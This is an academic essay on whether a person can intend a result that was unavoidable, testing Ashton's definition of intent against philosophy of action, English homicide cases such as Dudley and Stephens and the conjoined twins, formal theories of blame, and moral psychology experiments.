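2. *x* fails in at least one future that was open before the choice.

Without the second condition, everyone would always be seeing to it that two plus two is four. The condition also implies that Jones does not see to it that Smith dies, because Smith dies in every future open to Jones.

By the first requirement, *x* holds in every future that the chosen action *a* keeps open, so a future in which *x* fails must be one that some other action *a′* keeps open. If every open future has some chance of happening, then *P*(*x* | *a*) = 1 and *P*(*x* | *a′*) < 1. This is Ashton's less-likely-alternative condition for results that the chosen action guarantees.

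The resemblance does not show that Jones has no intent, because the deliberative stit describes what agents bring about and leaves out what they want. If the insurance bomber's device were certain to work, he would see to it that the passengers died, just as he would see to it that the insurer paid. Jones's case is also a problem for the deliberative stit as an account of bringing things about, because it treats him the same as a neighbour who spends the evening watching television. Neither sees to it that Smith is dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that stit logic cannot express what would have happened under other conditions, and predict that it will struggle with standard puzzles about causation, of which the case of Jones and his poison is one.

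Velleman's view helps Ashton less than it first seems to, because Velleman uses "intention" in a narrow sense. He draws on the distinction between plans and goals in Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). In Velleman's example, an academic applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she cannot take both. She can reasonably aim at both and let the institutions decide, but she cannot reasonably plan to have both. Strictly speaking, she cannot plan on having either, because neither is up to her. We would still say, in a broader sense, that she is updating her CV "with the intention" of getting the fellowship. This broader sense covers any goal with which a person acts, and Velleman thinks that having a goal does not settle anything.

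Direct intent is intent in the broader sense. Ashton's assassin fires from so far away that he cannot settle whether he hits his target. By Velleman's standard, the assassin intends to try, and hitting the target is only his goal. But Ashton holds that the assassin directly intends to hit the target. If Ashton used the settling condition to show that nobody can intend an unavoidable result, he would also have to deny that the assassin intends to hit his target.

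For Velleman, a goal is something that motivates you to take measures you believe are conducive to it. Whether an unavoidable result can be a goal then depends on whether a conducive measure has to make the result more likely or only has to produce it. If it has to make the result more likely, nothing is conducive to a death that is already certain. Jones's poison does not make Smith's death more likely, but it does produce it, and Jones knows that it will. Locke's man does nothing that produces his staying in the room or makes it more likely, so it seems right to say that he is merely glad to be there.

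The settling condition is also less strict than it sounds. Velleman first used it to raise a problem about shared intentions. If two people each intend that "we" will lift a sofa, each seems to be settling what the other will do, which leaves the other nothing to settle. Bratman replied that each can intend it if each one's intention depends on the other's, and Velleman conceded in a footnote that this refuted his objection. So a person can settle something without sole control over it. This doesn't by itself help Jones, because the sofa stays on the floor unless both people lift it, whereas Smith dies whatever Jones does.

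A man knows that his sister will drag him out for a walk at three o'clock if he hasn't already been. At two he goes for one, because he likes walking. He would have gone for a walk this afternoon in any case, but he plainly intended to take one. He decided to walk, walked because of that decision, and knew this as he set off. If that is enough for settling, then Jones settles whether Smith will die, since his decision actually causes Smith's death. If settling also requires that the matter would otherwise have been open, the walker does not intend to take a walk this afternoon. Velleman could say that the walker intends something more specific, such as to go of his own accord at two, which was up to him.

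### Killing Smith and wanting him dead

The same move suggests a compromise about Jones. He intends *to kill Smith himself*, which he could have avoided, but not *that Smith be dead*, which he could not have avoided. Ashton would then be right about outcomes, but Jones would still have a murderous intention.

Peter van Inwagen makes a similar distinction about responsibility. He holds that an event could not have had different causes, so Smith's death from Jones's poison is a different event from the death a bullet would have caused. Jones could have prevented the death by poison and can be responsible for it. But he is not responsible for the fact that Smith is dead, because Smith would have been dead anyway.

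This compromise needs care when applied to intent. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the story, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith, so Jones kills Smith either way. To pick out something he could have avoided, we would have to say that he intends to kill Smith *with poison*, or *without Black's encouragement*. But Black could make the poison unavoidable too, by planning to hypnotise Jones into using it. Each time we find something Jones could have avoided, we can give Black a better backup plan.

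*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply to Frankfurt. Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could still either give that sign or not. So there is always something Jones could have done differently, though it may be very slight, and that might be enough to save the principle Frankfurt attacks. But it doesn't help decide what Jones intends. He was trying to kill a man, not trying to avoid hesitating. An alternative matters to intent only if it involves something the agent cares about, and the flicker need not.

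Fischer, writing later with Mark Ravizza, rejected van Inwagen's view that people are never responsible for facts they could not have prevented. Roughly, they set aside any backup that was never triggered and ask whether the outcome would have been different if the agent had moved differently. With Black set aside, Smith would have lived if Jones had not used the poison, so Jones can be responsible for the fact that Smith is dead. They contrast this with a case in which a missile is already on its way to a city and a woman can only steer it towards a less crowded district. The launch actually happened, so they do not set it aside. The missile will hit the city whatever she does, so she is not responsible for that.

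This distinction seems sensible for the woman, who is in much the same position as the loving parent at the window. It is less convincing for the hateful parent. The fire in the tall building has already started, so apparently we cannot set it aside either, and he would not be responsible for the fact that the child is dead. Whether or not that is right about responsibility, it would be a strange way to decide what he intends. He is throwing the child out to be rid of it, and that is his aim whether the other cause of death is already at work or would operate only if he changed his mind.

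The compromise does describe some people correctly. Two friends are having dinner, and each will pay if the other doesn't. One of them takes the bill because it is his turn. If his card is declined and his friend pays, the restaurant has its money, but he has failed to do what he intended, which was to pay the bill himself. A vengeful Jones might be like this, and feel cheated if Smith died of a heart attack before touching the drink.

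Suppose instead that Jones stands to inherit Smith's money and doesn't care how Smith dies. He uses the poison only because he expects Black to make him use a gun otherwise. Jones doesn't know that someone has replaced the poison with sugar. Smith finishes his drink unharmed, and Black loses patience and shoots him. The vengeful Jones would have missed his chance at revenge, but this Jones gets what he wanted without killing anybody. He aimed at Smith's death all along, and he was certain from the start that he could not prevent it.

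## What criminal law does when death was coming anyway

Jones and Black are fictional, but judges have decided real cases in which someone killed a person already close to death. Ashton defends his definition as a reflection of what courts do, so these cases are a fair test of it.

### Smith's father in the burning house

The burning building comes from a 1990 note on intention by J. C. Smith, who used it to limit oblique intent. Under the Law Commission's very broad definition in its 1989 draft criminal code, a person intended a result if he was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". In Ashton's summary, Smith imagined a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the child will otherwise die in the fire but that the fall will cause grievous injury. Smith wanted the definition to make clear that nobody obliquely intends a result if his purpose is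 to avoid it.

The Commission published a narrower definition in 1993, which Lord Justice Brooke quoted in the Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), a case about whether surgeons could separate two babies. Under the new clause, a person intends a side effect if he knows that achieving his purpose would normally bring it about. Ashton modelled part of his definition on this clause. It has no separate exception for people who are trying to avoid the side effect, but its wording has some of the same effect. If the father's purpose is for the child to live, achieving it would mean that the child does not die, so he does not intend the child's death.

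The clause gives the father less protection on the question of injury. He knows that he could save the child's life and still break its legs, so he intends serious injury. If the child then died, he would have the intent required for murder. Smith's exception would help him only if we treated the broken legs as part of the harm he was trying to avoid.

Parliament never enacted the Commission's bill. According to Brooke, Lord Steyn's speech in *Woollin* followed the Commission's suggestions, but the virtual-certainty direction omits the Commission's words about succeeding in a purpose. The direction therefore covers a father who knows that the fall is virtually certain to kill, although the jury need not find that he intended the death.

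Smith's exception depends on what the father is trying to do, whereas Ashton's condition depends on what else he could have done. Suppose a father throws his child from a window because he doesn't trust himself to carry it down a ladder, even though he thinks the ladder is slightly safer. Smith would excuse him, but Ashton's condition would count against him. Smith's exception would not cover a parent who throws a child for the insurance money, even if the death was unavoidable. Smith's note therefore does not support the idea that nobody can intend an unavoidable result.

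### The boy in the lifeboat

The best-known English case about killing someone who was likely to die anyway is the Queen's Bench Division's *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884). A storm had left four of a yacht's crew in an open boat, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They had no water, and their only food was two tins of turnips and a small turtle, which they caught on the fourth day and finished on the twelfth. On the twentieth day Thomas Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed Richard Parker, a boy of 17 who was too weak to resist. Brooks, the other crew member, had refused to agree to the killing, but all three men ate the body. A passing ship rescued them four days later.

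The jury set out the facts and asked the judges whether they amounted to murder. It found that the men would probably have starved within those four days if they had not eaten Parker, and that he was "likely to have died before them". It also found that there was no greater need to kill him than to kill any of the others.

Nobody disputed that Dudley had meant to kill. He killed Parker to get his body for food, so the death was a means to his end. Lord Coleridge, giving the court's judgment, said that deliberately killing the boy was clearly murder unless some recognised excuse applied. Coleridge did not doubt that the men had killed Parker, even though Parker's prospects of surviving were poor. He pointed out that they had acted on a chance of saving themselves while removing any chance Parker had. A ship might have come the next day, making the killing unnecessary, or might never have come,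 making it useless.

The defence relied on necessity, the argument that someone may break the law to prevent a greater harm. The judges refused to extend it to killing an innocent person to save oneself. Lord Coleridge asked who would judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of two lives. The Queen's Bench Division's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, a fuller report of the judgment, adds a suggestion from Mr Justice Grove. If the men could lawfully kill Parker, then without a rescue two of the survivors could lawfully kill the third, and the stronger of those two could kill the weaker. Three people might then be lawfully killed to give the fourth a chance of surviving.

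The court passed sentence of death, and the Crown commuted it to six months' imprisonment. This roughly followed Lord Coleridge's recommendation to leave mercy to the sovereign when a law seems too severe on individuals. He had written at length about the men's suffering and temptation, so the commutation was more likely due to sympathy for their ordeal than to the thought that Parker was dying anyway.

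Strictly, Parker's death was not unavoidable in Ashton's sense, because sparing him would have given him a small chance of rescue. He would also have lived longer, which matters if we define the result as his death at a particular time.

### Shortening a dying patient's life

In 1957 John Bodkin Adams, a doctor in Eastbourne, stood trial for the murder of Edith Morrell, an elderly patient to whom he had given large quantities of morphine and heroin. Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that it did not matter if she was already dying, because cutting a life short by weeks or months was murder just as much as cutting it short by years.

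But Devlin also told the jury that when a doctor can no longer restore a patient's health, he may do whatever is proper and necessary to relieve her pain, even if this incidentally shortens her life. He explained this as a matter of causation. If proper treatment meant that a patient died an hour or even a day earlier, people of common sense would say that the illness had killed her, not the doctor. The jury acquitted Adams.

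Later judges have accepted the rule about pain relief. In a 1993 case that Brooke quoted, Lord Goff said that a doctor may lawfully give painkillers to someone dying of cancer despite knowing they will shorten the patient's life. He too said that the law regards the disease as the only cause of such a death. The textbook writers Kennedy and Grubb find this artificial. They think the doctor intends and causes the death, in any proper sense of those words, but does nothing culpable because the law permits the treatment.

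Kennedy and Grubb's explanation is more convincing. If illness were the only cause of death when a doctor's dose hastens a dying patient's death, it would also be the only cause when a nephew gave her the same dose to inherit her house sooner, and no court would accept that. The doctor must therefore be excused mainly because of his purpose and professional role, and the causal language only expresses that decision. Lord Goff himself said that giving a drug *in order to* end a patient's life is unlawful, however great the suffering.

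The case of Nigel Cox, a hospital consultant, shows more clearly that intent can be proved without proving causation. In 1991 he injected potassium chloride, which can stop the heart and does nothing for pain, into a dying woman who was in terrible pain. Prosecutors could not prove that the injection had killed her before her illness did, so they charged him with attempted murder. The trial judge told the jury to consider his "primary purpose". The jury convicted him, and he received a suspended sentence.

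Cox may not have changed when his patient died, but the jury still found that he had intended to kill her. His choice of drug was strong evidence of this because the drug had no other plausible purpose. A huge dose of morphine might have been just as likely to kill her, so someone who compared only the probabilities of death would have missed the most revealing fact about his choice.

### The conjoined twins

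The judges discussed intent most fully in the conjoined twins case, decided in September 2000. The court called the girls Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she survived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood to her through a connecting artery. If surgeons separated them, Jodie had good prospects but Mary would die within minutes. Without surgery, Jodie's heart would fail and both girls would probably die within three to six months. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent. Brooke (2015) recalled in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* that the doctors all believed they had a duty to do everything they could to save Jodie.

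Mary would therefore die soon under either option, and nobody thought the surgeons wanted her to die. Lord Justice Ward disliked accusing them of "murderous intent", but he applied the *Woollin* test and concluded that they would intend to kill her, because they knew that cutting the artery was virtually certain to cause her death. Brooke agreed that an English court would inevitably find this intent. The test depends only on how likely death is if the surgeons operate, so they would still intend to kill Mary even though she would soon die anyway.

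The third judge, Lord Justice Robert Walker, disagreed about intent. According to a summary by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, he thought the surgeons' intention could be classified as saving Jodie's life. He did not think their foresight of Mary's death amounted to criminal intent in these unique circumstances. Mary's condition may have influenced him, since he also said that she would die because her body could not sustain her. But his main reason was the purpose of the operation, which would apply equally to a surgeon whose patient was not doomed.

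All three Court of Appeal judges accepted the narrower meaning of intention under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention forbids anyone to deprive another of life "intentionally", and the judges held that this applies only where the purpose is to cause death. Whether the surgeons intended to kill Mary therefore depended partly on which law applied.

The judges also had to decide whether the operation would cause Mary's death. The judge at the first hearing had compared the operation to withdrawing food from a patient who could not recover, which the House of Lords had treated as an omission. The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because the surgeons would cut into Mary's body and clamp her artery. Ward accepted that "in one sense" she would die because she was incapable of living. But he thought the operation would be a cause, because it would hasten her inevitable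 death just as a lethal injection hastens the death of a terminally ill patient.

Counsel also asked the judges to apply the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it can be permissible to do something with a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act is good in itself.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The good effect does not come about through the bad one.
4. There is a sufficient reason to allow the bad effect.

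Ward accepted that the doctrine of double effect could apply when a doctor relieves a patient's pain but shortens that patient's life. He and Brooke would not extend it to an operation that benefited one patient but killed another. Church authorities had done so in 1977, when Catholic nurses in Philadelphia sought advice about a similar operation. They argued that the surgeon would tie an artery to protect the surviving twin from poisons in the dying twin's blood, not to end the dying twin's life. Brooke thought this argument had no chance of succeeding in an English court.

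Ward and Brooke instead held that killing Mary would be lawful. Brooke relied mainly on necessity, using a test from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen. The person must act only to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, do no more than is reasonably necessary, and cause no harm out of proportion to the harm avoided. The requirement of inevitability applies here to Jodie's death without the operation. Mary's prospects matter when comparing the harms, because she had only a few months to lose.

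Ward thought the doctors had conflicting duties. Operating would kill Mary, but he thought failing to operate might in law amount to killing Jodie, who was also their patient and would almost certainly die without the operation. Because either choice could be unlawful, he concluded that the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence on Jodie's behalf, because Mary's dependence on Jodie was killing Jodie.

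Ward added that a doctor may not kill a patient merely because that patient cannot survive. Mary's continued life also had to threaten Jodie's, and there had to be no way of saving Jodie without causing Mary's death. Brooke likewise adopted a submission that an intruder who broke into the hospital and stabbed Mary would have been within the law of homicide. He would have had no defence based on the fact that she was dying, even though that fact could help to justify the surgeons' actions.

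### Passengers on a doomed aircraft

The case for killing someone who is already doomed seems strongest when it would save many others and shorten the victim's life by only a few minutes. Brooke discussed an incident from the 1987 ferry sinking at Zeebrugge. A young man frozen with cold or fear had blocked a rope ladder for at least ten minutes while dozens of people below him were in danger of drowning. An army corporal told others to push him off, and he was never seen again. In lectures in 1989, J. C. Smith thought that a judge could distinguish this from *Dudley and Stephens* because nobody had to select a victim and the young man was preventing others from reaching safety.

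Brooke thought the same considerations would apply to a pilotless aircraft running out of fuel and heading for a densely populated town. The people on board were "destined to die", and bringing the plane down on waste ground would save many lives. He had also read the reasoning of rabbis whom the parents in Philadelphia consulted. The rabbis compared the weaker twin to a man whose parachute has failed and who grabs another man's legs. If the other man's parachute cannot support them both, he may kick the first man away because the first man is already "designated for death".

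In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 2005 law that allowed the defence minister, as a last resort, to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane that someone intended to use against people on the ground. The court held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others, violating the constitution's guarantees of life and human dignity. It rejected the argument that they had less protection because they were doomed, reasoning that human life deserves the same protection however long it is likely to last. The judges also doubted that officials could be certain enough, in the few minutes available, that everyone on board would die anyway.

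The German court ruled on what the state may authorise and left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot a plane down anyway. Its decision therefore does not show whether a pilot would intend the passengers' deaths. It does conflict directly with Brooke's view of justification, but the court and Brooke can both accept that the person who shoots down the plane kills the passengers.

The table shows where the victims' poor prospects made a difference.

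| Case | Intent | Causation | Justification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dudley and Stephens | No | No | No | Murder; the Crown reduced the sentence, probably for other reasons |
| Adams | No | Only for proper treatment | Helped to make pain relief the doctor's proper aim | Acquittal |
| Conjoined twins | Perhaps, for one judge | No | Yes | Operation lawful |
| German aircraft law | Not decided | Not decided | No | Law struck down |

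English courts generally treat hastening a death as killing, but they have no single way of dealing with the hard choices that follow. Double effect explains pain relief fairly well, although judges often express the result in terms of causation. The courts accepted necessity as a justification for the surgeons but not for the sailors. Withdrawing treatment can be lawful because judges classify it as an omission. In a 1987 case about people who kill under threats, Lord Hailsham preferred to leave the hardest cases to prosecutors, the parole board and the royal prerogative of mercy. English judges almost never treat the fact that the victim was about to die as a reason to find that a person had no intent to kill.

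### Does Ashton's condition concern only evidence?

Ashton could reply that these cases address a different question. His condition governs when we may infer an aim from someone's choice, while murder, necessity and double effect concern what follows once we know what the person did and intended. Dudley's purpose was obvious and the surgeons' was agreed, so nobody needed to infer either from the options available. Ashton could add that none of the victims faced an exactly equal chance of dying at the same time under every option.

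This reply works for the modest claim that choosing between equally deadly options is no evidence of a wish to kill, and nothing in the cases contradicts that claim. But the exemption becomes very narrow if the result is defined as shortening a life, as Devlin and Ward defined it. Mary might have lived for months without surgery, so the surgeons had an option that made her death that week much less likely, and by Ashton's formula they would *directly* intend it. Ashton's definition does not match what courts do on this point, since even Ward and Brooke, who thought that the surgeons would intend to kill Mary in law, did not think that her death was the surgeons' purpose.

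The reply also cannot support his claim that the condition prevents an agent from *intending* an unavoidable result. Suppose the intruder hates Mary and stabs her at the moment her heart would have stopped anyway. A court might doubt that he caused her death, as the prosecutors did with Cox's patient, but it could still convict him of attempted murder, which requires an intent to kill. In *R v Mohan* (1976), which Ashton cites for his account of direct intent, Lord Justice James described the intent needed for an attempt as a decision to bring about the offence "insofar as it lies within the accused's power". The intruder fits this description because he has decided to do everything in his power to kill Mary, even though he could not have kept her alive.

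## Whether a missing alternative removes intent or only blame

The intruder has decided to kill Mary, but how much blame he deserves for a death that was already happening is a separate question. Theories of responsibility often excuse people for results they could not have avoided, and some use a condition almost identical to Ashton's test for implicit aim. If that condition belongs to the theory of blame, a missing alternative could reduce what an agent is to blame for without changing what it intended.

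### An opportunity not to be the cause

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use game theory to work out who is responsible when several people together bring something about. They study accountability, which concerns whether others may fairly praise, blame or punish a person for what happened. They distinguish this from attributability, which concerns whether the person was the author of her conduct, and what ends and values lay behind it. In their view, we can condemn what someone does without holding her accountable, for example when her cruelty goes back to childhood abuse and she could not have chosen differently. Intent seems to belong with attributability, since it concerns the ends for which a person acts. If so, lacking an alternative might excuse someone from accountability without removing her intent.

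Accountability requires that a person chose autonomously, that her action was one of the causes of the result, and that she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The test for causation is the NESS test, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. The rescue did not depend on any one of them, but each was a necessary member of a pair strong enough to lift the trunk, so all three caused the rescue.

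Whether someone had an opportunity to do otherwise depends on what Braham and van Hees call the avoidance potential of an action. To measure this, we list what other people might realistically do and count the cases in which the action would not be a cause of the result. A person is responsible if her action caused the result and some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

Braham and van Hees apply this to two snipers who fire at the same victim at the same moment. The second sniper is so keen to kill that he will shoot whatever the first one does, so there is only one case to count. The first sniper's avoidance potential is 0 if he shoots, because he is then a cause of the death, and 1 if he holds his fire, because he is then not a cause. He is therefore responsible for a death that he could not have prevented. Braham and van Hees stress that he only needed to be able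 to avoid *causing* the death, and that their explanation has nothing to do with his intentions. In a later version, published in 2012, they also apply the theory to Frankfurt's example.

Their account of another case is less successful. Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One prefers a Bob Dylan concert, and the other will come to the wedding only if all three go, so Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. She later learns that the wedding was a fantastic party. Braham and van Hees think she is right to blame herself for missing it, but that she is not responsible for the three friends' failure to be there together, because she could not have brought all three there. This is surely correct, but their 2009 definition appears to imply that she is responsible for that failure. Joan became a cause of it by going to the cinema. She would not have been a cause if she had gone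 to the wedding alone, because the first friend's choice of the concert was enough to keep the three apart.

Joan's case has the same structure as the first sniper's. The obvious difference is that he was trying to kill someone, while she was not trying to keep her friends away from the wedding. If this is why we judge them differently, our judgments of responsibility for unavoidable results already depend on what the person intended, so we cannot use those judgments to decide when someone intends such a result.

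Braham and van Hees's theory gives a better result than Ashton's condition for people acting under threat. A carjacker tells a driver that he will use the car in a bank robbery and will kill the driver unless he hands it over. The driver could avoid contributing to the robbery by refusing, but the theory counts only alternatives that others could reasonably demand. Nobody could reasonably demand that he die, so he is not responsible for the people hurt in the robbery. Under Ashton's condition, the driver, like the bank clerk at gunpoint, shows an implicit aim at the robbery if refusal counts as an option.

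We can also apply the theory to the tall building case, assuming the child is certain to die whether the parent throws it or leaves it. If the parent is the only player in the game, every option ends in the child's death, so the parent's choice is not a necessary part of any sufficient set. The choice therefore does not cause the death, and the parent is not responsible. But we could include the fire as a second player that might not have burned. Throwing the child then causes its death, because the fall would kill it with or without a fire. Leaving the child still does not cause its death, because once there is a fire the child will die whatever the parent chooses. The parent who throws the child is now responsible, provided leaving it in the fumes was a reasonable alternative.

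The answer depends on whether we call the fire a player, which is uncomfortable. But for the question of intent, it matters more that each version gives the same answer for the loving parent and the hateful one. The theory compares what their actions cause, and their actions are identical.

### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much an action raises the probability of a result. Let *a* be the agent's action, *a′* an alternative and *x* the result. The difference the action makes is

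δ = max(0, *P*(*x* | *a*) − *P*(*x* | *a′*))

which is zero if the alternative was at least as likely to lead to *x*. They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of *a*, the degree of blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* is

δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

where *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

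The larger *N* is, the less the cost of avoiding an outcome reduces an agent's blameworthiness. When Bob lets Tom die rather than give up his own life, he raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. Suppose that doing nothing costs Bob nothing and losing his life costs him 99 points. If *N* is 100, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.01, but if *N* is 9,900, it is 0.99. The formula does not determine *N*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to vary with the situation and describe the size of the reduction as somewhat subjective.

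In their lever case, the agent could reduce the risk to only one of the six people, and he does not pull the lever. Ignoring cost, the figures are as follows:

| Death | Chance if he does nothing | Chance if he pulls | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sixth person | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If pulling the lever would have been 5 points worse for him than doing nothing, and *N* is 10, his degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and stays at zero for the other five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that a better option makes someone blameworthy for a particular result only if it is better in a way that affects that result. They compare this to a prosecutor deciding which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

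Because *N* is larger than any possible cost, the cost of the alternative can reduce the agent's blame but never remove it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is therefore above zero exactly when some alternative made the result less likely. If we use the agent's own probabilities, this is exactly Ashton's formula for implicit aim, so an agent was aiming at a death by his test whenever Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would assign it any blame for the death, and only then.

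They do not use blameworthiness as a test of intent, and it would be a bad one, because their own examples show that an agent can have either without the other. Someone who diverts the trolley to save five people does not intend to kill the man on the side track, but is fully blameworthy, in their sense, for his death, because he would otherwise have lived. (This does not mean that diverting the trolley was wrong.) The murderous Jones, whose backup is certain to succeed, intends a death for which his blameworthiness is zero.

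Zero blame is also hard to accept when many people cause a harm together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each reasonably believes that the others will overfish anyway, his own restraint would make little difference, so his degree of blameworthiness may be very low. Yet the group could easily have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this somewhat disconcerting, and suggest treating the group as a single agent with a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, then dividing the blame among its members.

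### Can responsibility carry the condition over to intent?

In the 2021 preprint, Ashton compared implicit aim with Beckers's condition that a responsible agent failed to minimise its chance of being responsible. In his later paper on AI systems, Beckers says more generally that the agent must believe it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. He acknowledges that this is circular, because it uses responsibility to define responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the circularity by asking whether the agent could have made the result less likely. Braham and van Hees avoid it by asking whether the agent could have made itself less likely to cause the result.

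Beckers combines the two in a degree of responsibility. He compares the agent's action *a* with the option *a′* that makes the result least likely. If several options tie, he takes the one least likely to cause the result. Provided that the agent is responsible at all, the degree is

*P*(*x* | *a*) − *P*(*x* | *a′*) + α × [*P*(*a* causes *x*) − *P*(*a′* causes *x*)]

The part in square brackets counts only if it is positive, and α is its weight. Suppose a soldier in the firing squad shoots although he is certain that the others will kill the prisoner. The first difference is zero, because the prisoner would die anyway. If his shot is sure to be one of the causes, the part in brackets is 1, because he would not have caused the death by holding fire. His degree of responsibility is therefore α. Beckers gives no value for α, so the formula leaves open how much responsibility remains when a death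 was unavoidable.

These theories are relevant to an argument Ashton could make for his claim. Ashton writes that someone who intended their action to bring about a result should certainly be morally responsible for it. If responsibility also requires an option that made the result less likely, then nobody can intend an unavoidable result.

The argument needs both premises, and each theory denies one of them. Beckers, like Braham and van Hees, thinks that people can be responsible for a death they could not have prevented, as long as they could have avoided causing it. Beckers cites a similar judgment by Fischer and Ravizza about an agent who knows that a result will follow whatever he does and chooses to cause it anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject the other premise, since in their theory Jones intends the outcome but is not to blame for it.

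Ashton's premise is more plausible if it concerns blame for *trying*. Anyone who tries to kill a person is normally to blame for the attempt, even if the person survives or would have died anyway. But then the argument no longer works, because the agent could have avoided the attempt even when the death was unavoidable.

### What people say about inevitable deaths

Psychologists who have asked people about killing someone already doomed have mostly asked whether the killing is acceptable. Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), in *Who Shalt Not Kill*, gave participants 24 dilemmas and asked how morally appropriate it would be for them to kill one person to save others. Their answers depended on whether the death was inevitable, whether the action was intentional, how physically direct the killing was and whether the participant was personally at risk. Participants with higher working-memory capacity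 found certain types of killing more appropriate than other participants did.

Moore and colleagues designed their study with inevitability and intentionality as separate factors, which would make little sense if nobody could intend an inevitable death. But they measured appropriateness, so their results do not show whether participants thought inevitability made a death less intended.

Huebner, Hauser and Pettit (2011) also measured permissibility in *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact in Folk-Moral Judgments*. In five experiments, they asked about harms that serve as a means to a greater good, which people often consider forbidden. Participants judged these harms more permissible when the victim ended up no worse off than he would have been anyway. They were less lenient when such a harm required direct physical contact, and their judgments also depended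 on whether the threat was mechanical, human or natural.

These harms were all means to an end, so the agent directly intends them under Ashton's rule about means. Leniency toward someone who harms a doomed victim therefore need not come from doubt about intent. Participants may have thought that the victim had less to lose. They may also have seen less intent in those cases, but we can't tell from their answers to a question about permissibility.

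Inevitability might also affect blame through judgments about causation. Martin and Cushman (2016) raise the possibility that people blame someone less for what he could not control because they see him as less of a cause of it. They acknowledge that this is not the most obvious explanation, since people routinely treat inanimate things as causes. But if it is right, someone could blame the hateful parent less for a death that was coming anyway and still be just as sure that he intended it.

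Experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado, which Beckers discusses, provide some evidence about how people assign responsibility when two agents act. When either agent's action was enough to produce the result, participants held an agent who acted typically more responsible than one who acted out of character. When the result needed both actions, they held the agent who acted out of character more responsible. Beckers explains the pattern by what each agent could expect. For example, two assassins might both shoot a victim when either shot is enough to kill, though one nearly always shoots and the other almost never does. The unreliable assassin could expect the victim to die anyway, so his shot added little to the chance of death. The reliable one could expect his shot to decide whether the victim died. On this explanation, people hold an agent less responsible for a result that looked likely without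 him, even though both assassins were trying to kill.

### Forced but willing

To test whether a missing alternative removes intent, we would need to compare people who want an unavoidable result with people who do not. The closest experiments are the three in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2006), in which participants read about a homicide and judged how responsible the killer was. The stories varied in how strongly circumstances forced him to act and how far he identified with the act, meaning that he endorsed it and accepted it as his own. Participants held him more responsible the more he identified with the act, even when circumstances left him no other option.

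This result fits poorly with any theory that makes an alternative necessary for responsibility, at least as a description of how ordinary people judge. It also resembles Frankfurt's view that it matters whether a person acted only because he had to. But Woolfolk and colleagues measured responsibility, and in their most extreme cases, including one with a mind-control drug, the killer could not avoid the *action*. Under Ashton's definition, such a killer fails the free agency requirement, like the parent behind the barred window, and it is doubtful whether he acts on an intention of his own. The hateful parent at the open window can choose what to do but cannot change the result.

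Wanting a death can also affect how people judge someone's character without affecting how they judge the act. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Uhlmann and colleagues in which a person wanted to kill one individual to save others. Participants thought badly of that person's character even when they judged the killing morally right. In another study, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they considered neither request wrong.

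A reader could judge the two parents at the window in the same way, accepting that throwing the child was no worse than leaving it but still thinking the hateful parent is a terrible person. That second judgment is about character, and Kupfer and colleagues note that what people think of someone's character can shape what mental states they see in him. If participants said that the hateful parent intended the death, some might only be expressing their dislike of him.

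Only the 2015 study by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked directly about intention. Ashton reports that they surveyed people about situations like the trolley problem and compared the intentions people inferred with those the study's formal definition predicted. This is the right kind of question for testing Ashton's principle, but in the trolley problem the death of the man on the side track is avoidable.

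None of these experiments varies an agent's motive while keeping the result equally likely under every option, and then measures whether participants think the agent intended it. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Participants could read about a parent at the window who knows all the relevant probabilities, throws the child and kills it. The parent's motive would differ between groups, and each theory makes its own predictions about whether participants would say that the parent intended the death.

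| The parent | If unavoidability rules out intent | If aim decides | If dislike of the parent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates the child and throws it to be rid of it, although the stairs are clear | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Hates the child and throws it to be rid of it, when it is certain to die either way | Not intended | Intended | Intended |
| Hates the child but throws it to spare it the fumes, when it is certain to die either way | Not intended | Not intended | Intended |

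The second version tests Ashton's claim. The third addresses the problem about character, since the parent is just as hateful but acts for the child's sake. The experimenters should also ask separately who or what caused the death and how much blame the parent deserves. Otherwise, people who think the fire was the real cause, or that the parent did no extra harm, might express this by saying he did not intend the death.

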